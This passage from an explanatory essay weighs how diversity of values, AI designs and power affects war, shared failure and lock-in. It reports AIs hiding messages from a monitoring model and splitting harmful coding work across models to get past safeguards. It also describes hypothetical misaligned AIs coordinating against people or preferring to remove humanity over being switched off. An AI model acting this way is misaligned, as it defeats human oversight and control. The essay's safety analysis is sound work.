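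Scientists have sometimes accepted such limits. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

A vote won't help if one country intends to go ahead whatever the result. It may also matter who votes, since the agents able to carry out a project may be the ones who always liked the idea, while those with doubts never built the means to do it.

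The usual objection is that progress often depends on people who defy the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support them, but reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that some rashness helped.

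History is also a poor guide to acts that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record the failures. It seems reasonable to require group approval for acts like releasing a dangerous virus, while leaving people free to take risks when others can correct their mistakes.

### When someone wants a catastrophe

The curse arises among agents who all want the best for everyone, but a large and varied population will also contain a few people who want to cause mass destruction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed. A "black ball" would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

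Nuclear weapons might have been a case where diversity made catastrophe more likely. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where it takes only a battery, a metal object and some glass. Governments there could not keep the method secret forever or confiscate all the materials, and he thinks people would destroy many cities.

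Bostrom's argument assumes that police can't reliably stop every individual, that countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and that people have widely varying motives. He calls people who would destroy civilization even if they would lose a great deal by it the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in ten million fits this description, a world of 8 billion contains about 800 of them.

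If only one person in a thousand had the training to use a weapon, and that training was unrelated to motive, the expected number of people both willing and able to use it would be 0.8, with about a 55% chance that at least one existed. Limiting access to dangerous technology therefore helps a great deal, but it may not be enough in a large population.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball. He counts an outcome as devastation, even without extinction, if at least 15% of the world's people die or the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. He thinks that preventing such devastation in general would require much stronger policing and global governance, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone. Narrower measures could help with particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that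 people wouldn't need their own DNA-making machines.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns that repression could create more people who want destruction. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who, embittered by persecution in Maoist China, invites aliens to invade Earth. If surveillance stopped 90% of attacks but made ten times as many people attempt them, as many would succeed as before. A novel isn't evidence of how often this would happen, but Ćirković's argument is a good reason not to assume that enforced uniformity would make people safer. He suggests working against totalitarianism and identifying dangerous technologies before anyone develops them.

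### More parties and more possible wars

Spreading power among more states or AIs also creates more opportunities for war. *N* parties form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parties form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Any pair could fail to reach a deal because of secrets, unreliable promises or the other causes of war. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of fighting over some period, the chance of at least one war is about 36% with 10 parties (1 − 0.99⁴⁵) and about 85% with 20.

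Real wars aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a worldwide crisis in which each of the 45 pairs has a 10% chance of fighting, and no risk of war otherwise. Each pair still has a 1% chance of war overall, but the chance of at least one war falls to about 10%. But the crisis would cause an average of 4.5 wars at once, which could be much harder to contain.

Dependence between wars can also make at least one war more likely. If parties that are already fighting avoid starting other wars, wars will be less likely to coincide, and more periods will contain at least one. With 45 pairs and a 1% chance of war for each, the chance of at least one war could reach 45% if no two pairs ever fought in the same period.

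The risk for each pair may depend on how many parties there are. Alliances can deter an attack, but can also draw more countries into a war. A war between two of ten small powers may also do less damage than one between two superpowers. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a world with fewer powers is safer. A single ruler would have nobody to fight, but could lock in its values.

### What if all the AIs are alike?

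Even if power is widely spread, similar parties might fight less. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the first advanced AIs will probably be similar to one another. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so most organizations would use copies of an existing one. Competitors training their own would imitate the method that had worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. AIs would also help build their successors, which would probably be much like them.

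Hubinger thought AIs this similar would coordinate easily, which would make war among them fairly unlikely. But they would probably also be either all aligned, meaning they tried to do what people wanted, or all misaligned. Misaligned AIs could wait and turn on people together, so people might get no warning from an earlier, failed attempt.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes one way similarity could lead to cooperation, based on reasoning that some decision theorists defend. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a near copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. If their choices match with probability *m*, the agent can expect 3*m* points from cooperating and *m* + 5(1 − *m*), or 5 − 4*m*, from defecting. By this reasoning, it should cooperate if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Other theorists object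 that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting still earns more whatever the copy does.

Similar AIs may still fight each other. One critic of Hubinger's argument pointed out that people are built very much alike and still fight. In Wyse and colleagues' trading games, copies of the same model broke many of their promises to each other. Hubinger accepted that AIs serving different people might come into conflict, but expected this to be much less dangerous than a conflict between aligned and misaligned AIs.

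The same critic doubted that AIs built in similar ways would all have the same goals, because companies would train them further for different tasks. Variety in goals could be good or bad. Suppose each new design has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If ten AIs share one design, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 10%. If each has its own design and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to 65%, but the chance that most are misaligned falls to about one in 7,000.

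Ten designs are therefore much more dangerous than one if a single misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe, and much safer if the other AIs can stop it. In practice, the designs would probably share some flaws, so the difference would be smaller in both cases.

### Too little cooperation or too much

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of AIs can fail. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as rival sellers keeping prices high.

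A varied population of AI agents seems more prone to miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to follow American driving rules, which require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, and either rule would have worked if both had followed it. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

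Using a single model everywhere could make relations among agents more peaceful or less, depending on the model. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of one model played a cooperation game over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time.

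Variety also lets people combine AIs with different weaknesses. In another study that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers tried to get AI models to write insecure code. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them each succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the work, giving the capable model the difficult but innocent parts and the weaker one the harmful parts, they succeeded 43% of the time, a danger that testing each model alone would have missed.

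### Can different AIs keep each other honest?

Of the possible failures, variety seems most likely to prevent collusion. Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), argues that people could safely use AIs they don't trust if those AIs checked one another. Some would compete to propose plans, others would look for faults, and people would choose among the plans with the AIs' help. Drexler thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely, and harder among many AIs that have different training and objectives, can communicate only through limited channels, and know that one honest member could expose the rest.

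The mathematics of the unilateralist's curse works in people's favor when one agent acting alone can prevent a disaster rather than cause one. Suppose twenty AIs could take part in a plot, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If all twenty are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is only 5%.

The drawback of letting any one agent veto a plan is false alarms. If twenty agents each wrongly reject 5% of safe plans, independently of one another, together they will block 64% of safe plans. People would do better to treat an objection as a reason to investigate than as a veto.

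Critics reply that AIs much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained from it, however carefully people had set them against each other. Even two AIs that wanted to use the universe for different purposes might both rather get rid of humanity and toss a coin for what was left than let people switch them both off. To make an AI indifferent between these outcomes, its designers would have to make it dislike the other's success as much as it valued its own.

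AIs plotting together would still need to trust each other. If people shut down every AI they caught in a plot except the one that reported it, an AI that expected another to report the plot would have reason to report it first. But this incentive would disappear if the AIs could make binding promises, perhaps by reading each other's code.

Evidence from simpler systems partly supports both sides. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins at German gas stations rose after many stations adopted pricing algorithms, which strongly suggests that rivals' algorithms had learned to collude. Margins rose by 28% in markets with only two competitors, but by 9% across all markets with any competition. Competing interests didn't prevent collusion, but it seems to have been weaker where there were more competitors.

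In another experiment, one language model hid messages to another in ordinary text while an equally capable model watched for them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. This supports Drexler's view that similarity helps AIs collude. It also shows that limiting AIs to plain English may not be enough to control what they tell each other.

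Drexler makes a good case that collusion isn't inevitable, and differences among AIs probably make it harder. But these experiments involved systems that people could outthink or at least study, so they are weak evidence about whether the same safeguards would hold against AIs that understood the safeguards better than the people who designed them. Checkers with different designs would also need enough power to stop a plot they discovered, but not so much that any one of them could cause a catastrophe alone.

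The table compares the likely effects of more diverse values, more diverse designs, and a wider spread of power, if nothing else changes.

| | War | Shared failure | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More diversity of values** | More likely, because agents have more to fight over and some may want destruction | Little direct effect, though rivals have more reason to expose each other's mistakes | Less likely if people who disagree have enough power to resist |
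| **More diversity of design** | More likely if agents misjudge each other, but alliances against humanity may be harder to form | Less likely to affect every system, but more likely that at least one fails | Less likely, because someone may notice an error that others miss |
| **Wider spread of power** | More pairs could fight, though each war may be smaller | Easier to contain if unaffected groups can act, but more agents could cause a disaster alone | Less likely, because no single agent can impose its values on everyone |
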